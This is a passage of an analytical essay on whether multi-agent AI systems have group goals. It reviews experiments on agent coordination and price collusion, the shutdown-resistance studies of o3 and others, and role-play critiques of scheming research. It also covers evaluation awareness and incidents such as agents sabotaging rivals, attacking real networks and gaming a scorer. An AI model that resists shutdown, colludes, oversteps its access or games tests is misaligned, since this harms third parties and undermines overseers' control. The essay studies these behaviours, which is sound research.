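Suppose the target is 203. If all ten agents guess 20, the total is 200, which is too low. If they all move to 21, it is 210, which is too high. Agents that reason identically could alternate between 20 and 21 indefinitely. They could hit the target if, for example, three guessed 21 while the other seven stayed on 20.

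Riedl ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents in each of three conditions. In the first, agents received only the rules and a suggested strategy of guessing the midpoint of the remaining range. In the second, each agent also had a persona, such as an engineer who likes classical music. In the third, agents had personas and an instruction to consider what the others might guess and to complement them.

To test whether the ten agents in a group were more than separate guessers, Riedl measured synergy, the information that several agents provide jointly but not individually. Suppose two agents each choose "high" or "low" at random, and the group succeeds in the next round if their choices differ and fails otherwise. If we know only one agent's choice, the chance of success is still one half, so that choice gives us 0 bits of information about the result. If we know both choices, we can predict the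 result with certainty, so together they give us 1 bit, all of which is synergy. If the agents instead always make the same choice and succeed when it is "high", either agent's choice alone gives us the full bit, so their information is redundant.

One of Riedl's tests measures how much information the group's current state gives about its next state, then subtracts the information each agent gives by itself. A positive score means that the group's current state gives more information than the agents' separate contributions added together. The pair whose choices must differ scores 1 − (0 + 0) = 1, and the pair that always agrees scores 1 − (1 + 1) = −1.

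Synergy can appear by coincidence in a short game, so Riedl compared the real games with shuffled versions. Swapping guesses between agents within a round removes any lasting roles, and rearranging the timing disrupts how agents adjust to one another. If the shuffled games show as much synergy as the real ones, there is no reason to think the agents' roles or mutual adjustment produced it.

A test of pairs found significant synergy in 37% of the groups with plain prompts, 44% of those with personas and only 18% of those told to consider the other agents. On the whole-group test, the combined result for all groups was highly significant, but only 3.5% of groups were individually significant at the 5% level. That is no more than chance would produce, so we can't conclude much about any one group. The guesses of three agents jointly helped to predict the group's later error only in the groups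 told to consider the others, and agents in those groups also developed the most distinct roles. The three conditions did not differ significantly in how often the groups hit the target.

Synergy does not show that a group has a goal, because it measures joint structure regardless of whether that structure helps or harms the group. The two agents whose choices must differ would have the same score if different choices made the group fail. Riedl notes that such structure also arises in simple systems, such as the spread of a contagion. Every prompt in the game also gave the agents a goal by telling them to help the group reach the number, and the last condition told them how to coordinate as well. The experiment is good evidence that prompts can make agents complement one another, but it gives no evidence that the agents adopted a goal of their own.

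A perturbation could test how robust the coordination is. Suppose that after a group has reached 203, the experimenter fixes one agent's guess at 30. The other nine now have to total 173. They will lower their guesses in response to "too high" feedback, but each agent would do that without any coordination. If all nine guess 19, the group's total is 201, and if they all guess 20, it is 210, so they need a new division, such as two agents on 20 and seven on 19. If groups that have played together find such a division faster than groups assembled from agents of different games, the members have learned something about working with one another, although their goal would still be an assigned one.

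### Forty-five agents and a shared forum

Riedl's agents had almost no information about one another, but those in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) could talk freely on a forum. In one experiment, 45 agents with identical prompts searched 15 open-source software projects for security flaws and reviewed one another's findings. A separate agent decided which findings were valid and new. For comparison, other agents searched independently, each in a part of the code that the researchers assigned to it.

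With Claude Mythos Preview, the group of 45 agents found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, or roughly 100,000 tokens per flaw. The independent agents found 21 using 6.5 million, or roughly 310,000 per flaw. But about half of the flaws the group found were outside the core directories where the independent agents had to look. Within those directories, the two methods used about the same number of tokens per flaw. They found mostly different flaws, with only 12 in common.

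The agents with a forum built tools and began to specialise in particular kinds of flaw, although their prompts were the same. This is some evidence of group organisation, but each agent may have read the forum and chosen work that nobody else was doing. The experiment cannot show how much the forum mattered because the independent agents also had less freedom to choose where to search. A fairer comparison would give both sets the same search area and number of tokens, and close the forum for only one set.

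Some of Anthropic's other results can be explained without group-level effects. When 30 agents started building a game at the same moment, 18 gave their branch of the code the same name. In another experiment, agents could talk to one another and were free to build anything impressive, yet more than half chose one of two kinds of project. Copies of one model tend to make the same choice in the same situation, and an observer could easily mistake this for agreement.

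The same tendency can seriously damage a shared system. When agents had to get their jobs through a queue with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate, they flooded it with requests. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs. Together, the agents defeated what each of them was trying to do, so this behavior does not reflect a collective goal.

### Making one seller undercut the others

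Anthropic also placed three to eight agents in a simulated market. They all sold the same product and had the same wholesale cost, and each had to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. The researchers then removed all direct communication, but the agents still matched prices to the penny by using a public board that listed everyone's prices.

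The agents could communicate through the listing board, so they did not have to coordinate without information from one another. Matching prices are also weak evidence of collusion, because sellers with equal costs will match whether they collude at a high price or compete until the price is close to cost.

Economists can investigate further with a forced-deviation test. They make one seller undercut the others for a round, then let it set its own price again and watch how the sellers respond. Suppose two sellers each pay 10 for a product and charge 14, and 100 customers divide equally between them. Each seller earns 50 × 4 = 200 per round. If the experimenter makes one seller charge 13, all the customers go to it, and it earns 100 × 3 = 300. Its rival then retaliates, and both charge 11 for two rounds, earning 50 each per round. Over the three rounds, the seller that undercut earns 400,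 instead of the 600 it would have earned by staying at 14. If both sellers then return to 14, the threat of retaliation can explain why neither normally undercuts.

Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello introduced this test to research on pricing algorithms in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020). Their sellers were simple programs that learned from rewards and could not communicate. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its price too, and both then gradually returned to the earlier high price.

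This response is much better evidence of collusion than matching prices, because competitive sellers would have no reason to raise their prices again together. It is not conclusive, since a program that copies the lowest price and then raises its own a little each round would produce a similar price curve. The experimenter could vary how deeply and how long the chosen seller undercuts, and check whether the retaliation is strong enough to make undercutting unprofitable. Retaliation that strong would show that the sellers sustain a joint arrangement, but because it also serves each seller's own profit, it would not show that the group has any goal beyond theirs.

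Anthropic reports no forced-deviation test of its agents, although the experiment would need only one extra step. With language models, it is harder to find a market in which fresh agents compete. Cahyono piloted two market games with GPT-6-Luna and abandoned both because fresh agents did not compete at the start. If agents charge high prices from the beginning, the experimenter cannot tell whether a later return to high prices is a restored agreement or the model's usual choice.

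*The Subtle Art of Defection* (Kulshreshtha, Du and colleagues, 2026) studies deviation outside markets, in groups of language-model agents that share a limited resource. Groups of cooperative agents survived all 12 rounds without overusing the resource, but uncooperative behaviour could make a group collapse within one to seven rounds. Unlike the pricing programs, which had restored high prices, these groups did not reliably restore cooperation. The agents may have been unable to punish some uncooperative behaviour because they hadn't noticed it. Language models that Kulshreshtha and colleagues used as a defence failed to detect some of it.

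### Three agents with incompatible tasks

In the market, agents with competing interests reached a joint arrangement. Anthropic also tested agents whose tasks could not all succeed. Three copies of one model each had to rewrite the same software in a different programming language, and none knew about the others at first. The researchers watched them for four hours and ran 120 episodes with each model.

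The agents quickly assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose. They sabotaged one another's work, hid some of their actions, and in many runs locked the others out. The outcome depended strongly on the model. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs either ended by force or never settled. Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models mostly settled within two hours. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, though in some of them one agent first won by force and later reversed its actions.

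Individual goals are enough to explain the fighting, since each agent was trying to finish its assigned task. To reach a truce, however, agents had to stop following their instructions, and in many cases they apologised, cleaned up and asked for a human to intervene. In several episodes with Mythos 5, they agreed to compare the speed of the three versions, and the losers gave up their tasks. An observer would not have predicted this from the three assignments alone, but expecting the agents to look for a settlement all three could accept would have helped.

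The truce is among the better evidence for a group-level description, but the habits of the individual copies could also explain it. Each copy may have learned in training to stop and ask for help when it discovers a conflict, and three copies with that habit would reach a truce even if the group had no goal of its own. An experimenter could put one Mythos 5 agent against two scripted rivals that never negotiate. If the agent still stands down, its own habit is enough to explain the behavior. Repeating the test with three different models would also help distinguish the two explanations.

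### One agent compared with a team

If the same model behaves differently in a team than alone, something about the team must be responsible. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, compared teams with single agents on ten consulting projects and two software projects, all of which set business success against ethics. In the consulting projects, teams using Claude Opus 4.1 scored 0.55 higher than single agents on business success and 0.48 lower on ethics, on scales from 0 to 1. Human raters who read 74 of the proposals also judged the teams' work less ethical, rating it 0.38, compared with 0.72 for single agents.

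The ethics gap between teams and their members depended more on the model than on the team's structure. Shen and colleagues sampled 90 team designs, with 3 to 16 agents, and found that structure had only small effects. But when they switched to Opus 4.5, the gap in consulting shrank from 0.48 to 0.05. In a project to recommend news articles, the gap remained at 0.14. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 mini showed no general gap. Teams therefore do not generally behave less ethically than their members.

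One of their observations does resemble a group overcoming an obstacle. When some agents raised ethical objections or refused to contribute to a proposal, their colleagues ignored them, stopped emailing them, and continued the project without them. A group goal could explain this, but so could individual goals, because an agent with a deadline has its own reason to write to colleagues who help. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter could add an agent that is equally unhelpful but complains only about formatting. If the others exclude it just as quickly, they are probably avoiding unhelpful colleagues rather than protecting the proposal from ethical criticism.

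Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) examined the two software projects in more detail in *Aligning AI Teams*. A manager divided the work among eight programmers, who could not message one another. One project was a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was required to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Treating a patient costs $4,000, discharging one costs $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients have sepsis. Even a perfect program has to treat 27 patients to reach 95%, which costs 27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500 = $144,500, or $1,445 per patient. The agents therefore had to give up one requirement to meet the other.

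The teams tended to sacrifice safety. With Mythos Preview, the teams' programs caught a share of sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower than a single agent's programs did. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but only about 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6. In the news project, the gap was smallest with Mythos Preview, at 3 points, and ranged from 12 to 17 with the other four models.

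Srinivasan and colleagues attribute the sepsis results to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member leaves a problem to somebody else, rather than to the teams adopting cost-cutting as their goal. The teams tested the assembled program less often than a single agent did, noticed harmful results less often, and were less likely to fix them. Across the five models, single agents scored 24 points higher on safety than teams. After the researchers accounted for testing, noticing and fixing, the difference fell to 4 points.

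This analysis has weaknesses. The language model that labelled the behaviour had access to each run's final result, which could have influenced its labels, although it had to support them with quotations. In the news project, the three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7. An intervention provides better evidence. The researchers had the manager write a safety document and put one programmer in charge of the whole system's safety, with permission to change any file. In the sepsis project, this brought teams back to the safety level of single agents. Group chats and mutual reviews did not reliably do so. A team committed to low costs might have undone the safety lead's changes, but there is no sign of that in the results.

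In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) studied agents that serve different users but share a resource, using 77 scenarios across four simulated settings. They compared one coordinator serving everyone with teams in which each user had a separate agent, and tested the teams with and without messages. In one setting, the users were researchers who shared a limited computing budget overnight. With Claude Opus 5, the coordinator achieved 64% of the best possible result, a team with messages 30% and a team without messages 7%. As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of agents that did anything fell from 82% to 25% with GPT-5.6-sol and from 66% to 10% with Sonnet 5.

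These failures can occur without a hidden group goal. The agents had no common goal, and some failures occurred because an agent acted before reading its messages. In a setting where personal assistants arranged meals and trips, one user made a special request, such as ordering only a side dish. The request was sent to the agent placing the final order or booking in 94% to 99% of the completed team runs, but it had entered that agent's context before the agent acted in only 47% to 67% of them. Paliskara and colleagues then reran failed episodes and blocked the final step until the agent had read its messages. With Opus 5, the agents honoured the request in 73.1% of these reruns, compared with 45.5% of reruns without the block.

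More communication did not always help. In a simulated clinic, agents had to find appointments for urgent patients in a full calendar and rebook the patients they displaced. Opus 5 teams succeeded for 81.0% of the urgent patients when they could not send messages and 69.5% when they could. The agents without messages could still read shared patient notes and the calendar, just as the sellers in Anthropic's market could read the listing board. An experimenter who closes a channel therefore also has to check which files, boards and calendars the agents can still use to influence one another.

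## Prompt wording, role-play and awareness of testing as rival explanations

Every experiment described so far began with text in which researchers gave the agents a task, usually a role, and sometimes a story with something at stake. An elicitation effect is a change in measured behaviour caused by how a test prompts or equips the model.

Prompt wording and role-play can create the goal that the experimenter then finds. Suppose an experimenter tells the team of four that its report must be published no matter what, that the client will go bankrupt otherwise, and that the planner is a veteran editor who has never missed a deadline. If the team then bypasses its own checker, the experimenter has mostly learned that the agents obey forceful instructions and play the roles they are given.

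A test can also fail to reveal a goal that the agents have. The same team might drop the report because the prompt made it sound optional, much as Gemini 2.0 Flash built shorter towers when Everitt and colleagues told it that its answer didn't matter. The researcher agents might have no other way to get the documents because they lack web search. Or the planner might suspect that it is being tested and do what it thinks the testers want to see.

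### The shutdown experiments

The best-documented dispute about these effects concerns single agents. In July 2025, members of Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, published *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2025). They gave each model a series of simple maths problems on a computer it controlled by typing commands. Partway through, a message warned the model that the computer was about to shut down. The model could allow the shutdown and leave the problems unfinished, or disable the shutdown script and carry on. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the script in 79 of the first 100 runs.

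The researchers then told the models to allow the shutdown. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro complied every time, but three OpenAI models still sabotaged the script in some runs. Critics objected that the instructions conflicted, since a model could not both finish the problems and let the computer shut down. Schlatter and colleagues therefore tried four clearer wordings. The first told the model to allow the shutdown "even if you have not completed the task". The second turned this into a formal condition, the third put the key words in capitals, and the fourth added that the instruction "should take priority over literally any other instruction". Resistance fell, but OpenAI's codex-mini still prevented the shutdown in 47% of runs even though its instructions covered the case of an unfinished task.

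Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda replied in Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025). They built a similar environment in which asking for the next problem would trigger the shutdown, and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times with each prompt. The model asked for the next problem straight away in only 7% of runs when the prompt gave no instruction about shutdown, and in 84% when the prompt told it to comply. In the runs where it still held back, it wrote in its reasoning that it needed to finish the task or save its work. When the researchers added that the shutdown instruction took precedence over all others, and that complying meant continuing to ask for problems, the model complied in every run.

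They also tried to provoke a survival instinct by telling Gemini that it would be wiped and replaced by a newer model. It still complied in all 1,000 runs. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini made no attempt to avoid shutdown in 500 runs with the clarified instructions, whether or not they were threatened with replacement. In a control experiment, the shutdown request arrived only after the model had submitted its answers, so it had no unfinished work to protect. All three models always complied.

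Palisade later tested 13 models, and Thorstad's *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) gives the rates for the three that resisted most. The table lists these rates alongside the figures for Gemini.

| Instruction about shutdown | o3 | GPT-5 | Grok 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88–95% | 88–95% | 88–95% | 93% |
| Allow the shutdown | 2% | 0% | 72% | 16% |
| Allow it even if this interferes with the task | – | – | 67% | – |
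| Shutdown takes priority over everything else | – | – | 2% | 0% |

The columns are not fully comparable, because the exact wordings and the definitions of resistance differed. Palisade counted a run as resistance only if the model got past the shutdown, while the Gemini figures include every run in which the model did anything other than comply at once, such as listing the files on the computer. But in every column, a sentence or two of instructions changed the rate far more than most disturbances in earlier experiments changed any outcome.

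BlueDot's *Shutdown resistance revisited*, a one-week replication with o4-mini, confirmed both Palisade's and Google DeepMind's results on a small scale. The model bypassed the shutdown in about 15 of 100 runs with Palisade's prompt and in none of 100 with Google DeepMind's wording. The rate in Palisade's own, larger sample was 23.4%. Zero in 100 runs is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%.

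### What the clearer instructions left unexplained

Ambiguity explains most of the result, but some of it is still puzzling. Grok 4 resisted in 67% of runs under an instruction that most people would find clear. Moving the permission to shut down from the user's message to the system prompt made OpenAI's models sabotage the script more often, although OpenAI trains its models to prioritize developers' instructions over users', and Schlatter and colleagues could not say why.

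They also found that resistance rose in every model they tested when they added that the computer held the model's only copy and that it would "never run again". The increase could reflect a wish to survive, but a commenter on their post added nearly the same line to a prompt that described the exercise as a game in which the model would earn points for letting the shutdown happen. Resistance then stayed between 0 and 2 runs in 100 for o3, o4-mini and codex-mini. The commenter suspected that these models act as if an automatic grader will score every task, as often happened in training. The o3 result is the most convincing of the three because the commenter had adjusted the prompt using the other two models.

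The two teams disagree less than their titles suggest. Palisade's post reports that models often justified the sabotage by their need to finish the task, and the Google DeepMind researchers do not rule out a mild preference for survival. The sharper disagreement is in the comments under the reply. One commenter argued that an agent which blocks its own shutdown to finish a maths quiz is already following the reasoning people worry about, that almost any goal is easier to reach if nobody switches you off. A strong instruction may override that reasoning in one case without removing it. Another commenter thought the experiments gave evidence only of agents that resist shutdown because of the task they have just received, not of agents that would protect themselves whatever the task.

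The second commenter's distinction is the more useful one for studying goals. If a sentence in the prompt can stop the behaviour, the goal behind it probably came from the prompt too. Another suggestion in the same discussion would test this more directly by training the competing goal into the model, so that no instruction states it, and then checking whether the model still resists. Thorstad adds that the studies used a single task in which nobody could be harmed, and that most of the resistance that remained after the instructions were clarified came from one of the 13 models.

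### Playing a part

Schlatter and colleagues also mentioned the possible explanation that the models might have been playing someone trying to avoid death, like an actor in an improvised scene. Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds had described language models as role-playing in *Nature* in 2023. On this account, a model has no single character of its own. It continues in whatever part the prompt suggests, and the goals an observer sees belong to that character.

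In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) use this account to criticise research on scheming, which means pursuing unintended goals covertly and strategically. They work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. They point out that an accomplished actor can play a gangster who betrays his friends, and even improvise new scenes in the role, but that we learn little from this about what the actor wants or would do offstage.

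The title of Summerfield and colleagues' paper refers to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. Researchers were excited about this work until the psychologist Herbert Terrace reviewed recordings of his chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been unknowingly prompting his signs. Summerfield and colleagues see similar weaknesses in work on scheming. Researchers rely on striking anecdotes, leave out control conditions, have no agreed theory of what would count as scheming, and describe models as if they had beliefs and desires. In one well-known study, researchers told a model to give wrong answers to dangerous questions and compared it with one told to answer correctly. The first model did worse, which is also what we would expect if models simply follow instructions.

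They propose a control for the shutdown experiments in which a model is told to recommend one dessert and then learns that another is better. If it wavers between the two, it is handling contradictory instructions the same way as a model that wavers between finishing its problems and shutting down, but nobody would call the dessert result an existential risk. The comparison is fair only if the two conflicts are equally ambiguous, which an experimenter would have to check. The control also challenges how people interpret the shutdown experiments more than it challenges their practical importance. The Google DeepMind researchers still see a real risk of accidents when an agent ignores a shutdown order because it misunderstood its priorities.

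Role-play does not make an agent harmless either, because its tools work whatever part it is playing. Summerfield and colleagues accept that the ability to scheme alone creates some risk, but they consider it a smaller one, since people can tell a fully compliant model what to do. An incident at their own institute, AISI, in July 2026 shows how compliance can fail. The institute had asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, with internet access switched on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations.

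Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The belief that nothing was real may therefore have been more an excuse than a cause, although a direct question could also have made the model consider the matter more carefully than it did during the task. The investigators advise evaluators to take bad behaviour seriously even when a model reasons that the situation is a simulation.

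An experimenter can separate a stable goal from a role by changing the story while keeping the choice the same. In the team of four, the veteran editor could become a nervous trainee, or the planner could have no persona at all. If the team stops evading its checker, the role was probably responsible. The experimenter could also make the evasion pointless, for example by letting the team see that the client has already cancelled the order. An agent that wants the outcome has no reason to continue, while a character in a drama might carry on because evasion fits the story. Giving evasion a downside is a similar test. Baek, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment*, likewise use persistence across contexts to distinguish scheming from sycophancy, the tendency to give people what they seem to want. But if a role persisted through every change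 of story, it would predict behaviour as well as a goal does, and on Dennett's view there would be no reason not to call it a goal.

### Varying twelve factors independently

In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) ran the kind of controlled study that Summerfield and colleagues had asked for. They built 11 simulated workplaces that each gave a model the chance to do something its users would disapprove of. In one, a model that sorts messages for a chief executive could hide a recommendation to discontinue the model. They varied 12 features of these settings independently and collected 628,653 samples from 23 models.

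Six of the 12 features were strategic, meaning they affected whether misbehaviour would serve some goal. They included a threat to replace the model, a conflict between its goal and people's, and whether the misbehaviour would work. The other six included instructions to act independently, the date, and the amount of irrelevant text. The two sets explained the misbehaviour about equally well. For most models, the strategic features accounted for between 30% and 70% of what all 12 features together could explain.

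Instructions were among the strongest influences. Models misbehaved more when the prompt gave them a goal and less when it discouraged actions that people would not approve of. Whether the misbehaviour would work had only a small effect. Järviniemi and colleagues take this as some evidence that the models responded more to prominent parts of the story than to consequences, which fits the role-play account. However, the researchers had often made the threats and conflicts far more explicit than the information about what would work, so some models may have missed that information.

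In the first versions of Järviniemi and colleagues' settings, the models typically did nothing wrong, so the researchers had to change the settings until the models misbehaved. This can produce false findings. Suppose an experimenter writes 20 versions of a story about a threatened model, and the true rate of misbehaviour is 5% in all of them. With 20 runs each, there is about a 79% chance that at least one version will show misbehaviour in three or more runs, a rate of at least 15%. The experimenter picks that version, removes the threat, runs it again and gets about 5%. The threat seems to have tripled the rate, but it had no effect. To reduce this problem, the researchers judged each change by its effect across random combinations of the features. They still selected the settings for provoking misbehaviour, so the effects could differ in ordinary work.

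### Models that suspect a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition or suspicion that it is being tested, can make a model behave better because it thinks someone is checking, or worse because it thinks nothing is real. In the shutdown experiments, Gemini raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the challenge in 33% of the runs where it did not comply at once, and in 89% of such runs when the prompt had warned it in advance. In the discussion under the reply, one participant compared the situation to an escape room, where a player who is told that taking the key will end the game might assume that the real puzzle is to get around this.

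Models are fairly good at telling tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use to 12 models. Their measure, AUROC, is the probability that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6, and each company's newest model scored higher than its older ones.

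These measurements also depend on the questions used. Questions that brought out one model's awareness sometimes worked poorly on another, and using a fixed set lowered scores by up to 0.08. Which model had written the replies in a real conversation accounted for 11.25% of the variation in the ratings, when it should have accounted for none. Summerfield and colleagues object more fundamentally that a model that can classify transcripts may not apply the same classification to its own situation, just as a program that sorts photographs into indoor and outdoor scenes can't thereby determine whether its own computer is indoors.

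Newer models, however, do consider whether they are being tested. The UK's AISI published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) in December 2026. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's news report *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). A model can consider this possibility without believing it, and the figure does not measure how often the thought changed what the model did.

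Anthropic's own audit of the model addresses that question more directly. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) explains that an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states examined each transcript, and a judge model then scored it. In 43% of the transcripts, the judge found that the model had treated the situation as a test and that this had shaped a substantive choice. The figure was 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. The audit did not establish whether the choices became better or worse, or by how much. cheema argues that Anthropic should measure evaluation invariance, the extent to which a model behaves the same whether or not it believes it is being tested.

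A simple way to measure the effect of test awareness is to tell the model in half of the runs that it is being tested. peralice (2026) did this in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, with a task that tempted models to cheat. Adding a sentence that described the task as part of a benchmark cut Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. The result comes from one task and a few days' work, and peralice calls it tentative. *Value Leakage* (2026) tested whether models' own values bias their answers, and found that a similar note reduced the bias in almost every model. A large change also shows that the models were not already sure they were being tested, because otherwise the note would have given them no new information.

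Other evidence suggests weaker effects. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews several studies and reports that models that mention a test often behave more safely. However, it also reports that adding or deleting such remarks in the written reasoning of open-weight models changes their answers little, if at all. The remarks may have little influence on these models, or the models may recognise a test without writing it down. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that all six open-weight models it studied distinguish internally between tests and real use.

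Reassuring a model does not reliably remove its suspicion that it is being tested. Baek and colleagues told several open-weight models that they were in normal use with real people, and the models still classified the interaction as an evaluation in 15% to 55% of cases. Text written in the style of an AI researcher raised the rate by 13 to 27 percentage points. From this and other experiments, they suggest that some models misbehave in tests because they sense that misbehaviour would interest the researchers. They argue that a scheming model would behave well if it suspected a test. But they concede that such a model might not act on a suspicion it considers unreliable, so the argument shows only that their explanation is possible.

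*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* reports that an outside evaluator declined to assess one frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation of its assessment the possibility that awareness of testing is more common than the company believes.

### One prompt for the whole team

Researchers have mostly measured these effects in one agent at a time. Agents in a team often share part of their prompt, so one phrase can affect all of them.

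Suppose one in five wordings of an instruction makes an agent ignore a request to stop, and the other four never do. If each agent in a team of four gets its own randomly chosen wording, all four ignore the request in 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.16% of runs. If they share one randomly chosen wording, all four ignore it in 20% of runs, 125 times as often. An observer who expected the agents to act independently would take this as strong evidence of coordination, even though no agent had responded to the others.

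Personas can have a similar effect. Riedl's number-guessing groups behaved differently when their prompts contained personas, even though each agent had its own. A persona shared by every agent, such as "you belong to a close-knit team that looks after its members", would be more of a problem. In *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation*, Yang uses "peer-preservation" for models protecting other models from shutdown, as a way to organise earlier findings and not as a new measurement. If agents with the close-knit prompt protected a teammate, they might only be doing what the prompt suggested, so the experimenter would have to repeat the test without it.

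A whole team of agents can also come to suspect that it is being tested. An artificial detail in the user's request, such as a company name that appears nowhere on the web, may alert every agent that reads it. Or one agent may notice the detail and write that this looks like a test in the shared folder, where the others read it. The team would then change its behaviour together, and removing its goal would make no difference. People who steer several agents by hand, as some did on the social network Moltbook, can produce similar uniformity.

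### How much of an effect belongs to the wording

A factorial experiment, which tries every combination of several factors, can separate the effect of a goal from the effect of how the experimenter expresses it. Suppose the experimenter wants to know whether a goal of accuracy leads the team of four to look for other sources after the archive closes. The experimenter asks for correct citations in one version of the prompt and for the report as quickly as possible in another. Each goal has a plain framing and a dramatic one, in which the client faces ruin if the report fails. The experimenter writes three paraphrases of each combination, which makes 12 prompts, and runs each prompt 100 times. The invented figures below are the percentages of runs in which the team looked for other sources.

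| Goal | Framing | Paraphrase 1 | Paraphrase 2 | Paraphrase 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Plain | 52 | 60 | 68 | 60 |
| Accuracy | Dramatic | 74 | 80 | 86 | 80 |
| Speed | Plain | 22 | 30 | 38 | 30 |
| Speed | Dramatic | 62 | 70 | 78 | 70 |

An experimenter with only one prompt for each goal could reach opposite conclusions, depending on the prompts chosen. Comparing the third dramatic accuracy prompt with the first plain speed prompt gives 86 − 22, an apparent effect of 64 points. Comparing the first plain accuracy prompt with the third dramatic speed prompt gives 52 − 78, or −26 points, so the team appears to search less when prompted for accuracy.

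The full table allows a fairer estimate. The accuracy prompts average 70 and the speed prompts 50, so the goal makes a difference of 20 points. The dramatic prompts average 75 and the plain ones 45, so the framing makes a difference of 30. To compare their shares of the variation, the experimenter squares each figure's distance from the overall average of 60 and adds up the results, which gives 4,656. The goal moves each of the 12 figures 10 points from the average, contributing 12 × 10² = 1,200, or 26% of the total. The framing contributes 12 × 15² = 2,700, or 58%. Differences between paraphrases in the same row contribute 456, or 10%, though about a third of that would be expected by chance with 100 runs per prompt. Wording, which includes both framing and paraphrase, therefore accounts for 68% of the variation.

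The remaining 300, or 6%, is an interaction, meaning the effect of the goal depends on the framing. Asking for accuracy adds 30 points under the plain framing but only 10 under the dramatic one. This could be partly because there is less room for improvement near 100%, so Järviniemi and colleagues prefer to compare odds, the number of runs with the behaviour for every run without it. Under the plain framing, the odds are 60 to 40 for accuracy and 30 to 70 for speed, a ratio of 3.5. Under the dramatic framing, the ratio is only 1.7, so the drama does reduce the effect of the assigned goal.

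The team's response to the goal is still real, because under the plain framing the lowest figure for accuracy, 52, is above the highest for speed, 38. An experimenter who tested only dramatic prompts would have found overlapping figures and might have concluded that the goal hardly mattered. To check for awareness of testing, the experimenter could add the sentence about a benchmark to half the runs as another factor.

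A claim about the group requires one more comparison, in which all four agents receive the same paraphrase in half of the runs and each receives a different one in the other half. If the agents still change course together when their paraphrases differ, shared wording cannot be the reason, though a shared model or assigned goal could be. The experimenter can also give the dramatic framing to the planner alone, to see whether it reaches the other agents through the planner's messages.

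## Unplanned interruptions in running systems: OpenAI's agents and Moltbook in 2026

The groups in these experiments had at most a few dozen agents, and researchers chose every disturbance in advance. In 2026, breakdowns and security measures interrupted two far larger groups. The social network Moltbook went offline on January 31, and each agent could return only after its owner reconnected it. Within eight days in July, OpenAI's agents lost a message board, their main coordinators and their access to a company they were attacking. Both events can serve as natural experiments, but neither has matched runs without the interruption, so we have to work out what else changed at the same time.

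### Agents that were meant to work alone

OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 cybersecurity tasks. In each task, an agent had to break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a secret code as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. About 1,200 of them communicated through an unauthorised message board, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. These figures come from Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol.

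Within hours, the agents on the board could work out the secret code for any task without breaking into anything. If they had only wanted the right answer, they could have stopped there. But they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym, and they believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained the code in the wrong way. OpenAI used no such scorer, so they could have received full marks by submitting the code. Instead, they spent days trying to fool the scorer, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. The goal of passing the scorer, together with the false belief that it existed, predicts their behaviour much better than the goal of finding the right answer does. But passing the scorer was also each agent's own goal.

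We can look for a group goal by working out what responses to expect from the agents after each change if the group had one, and what to expect if they were only many similar agents with similar tasks.

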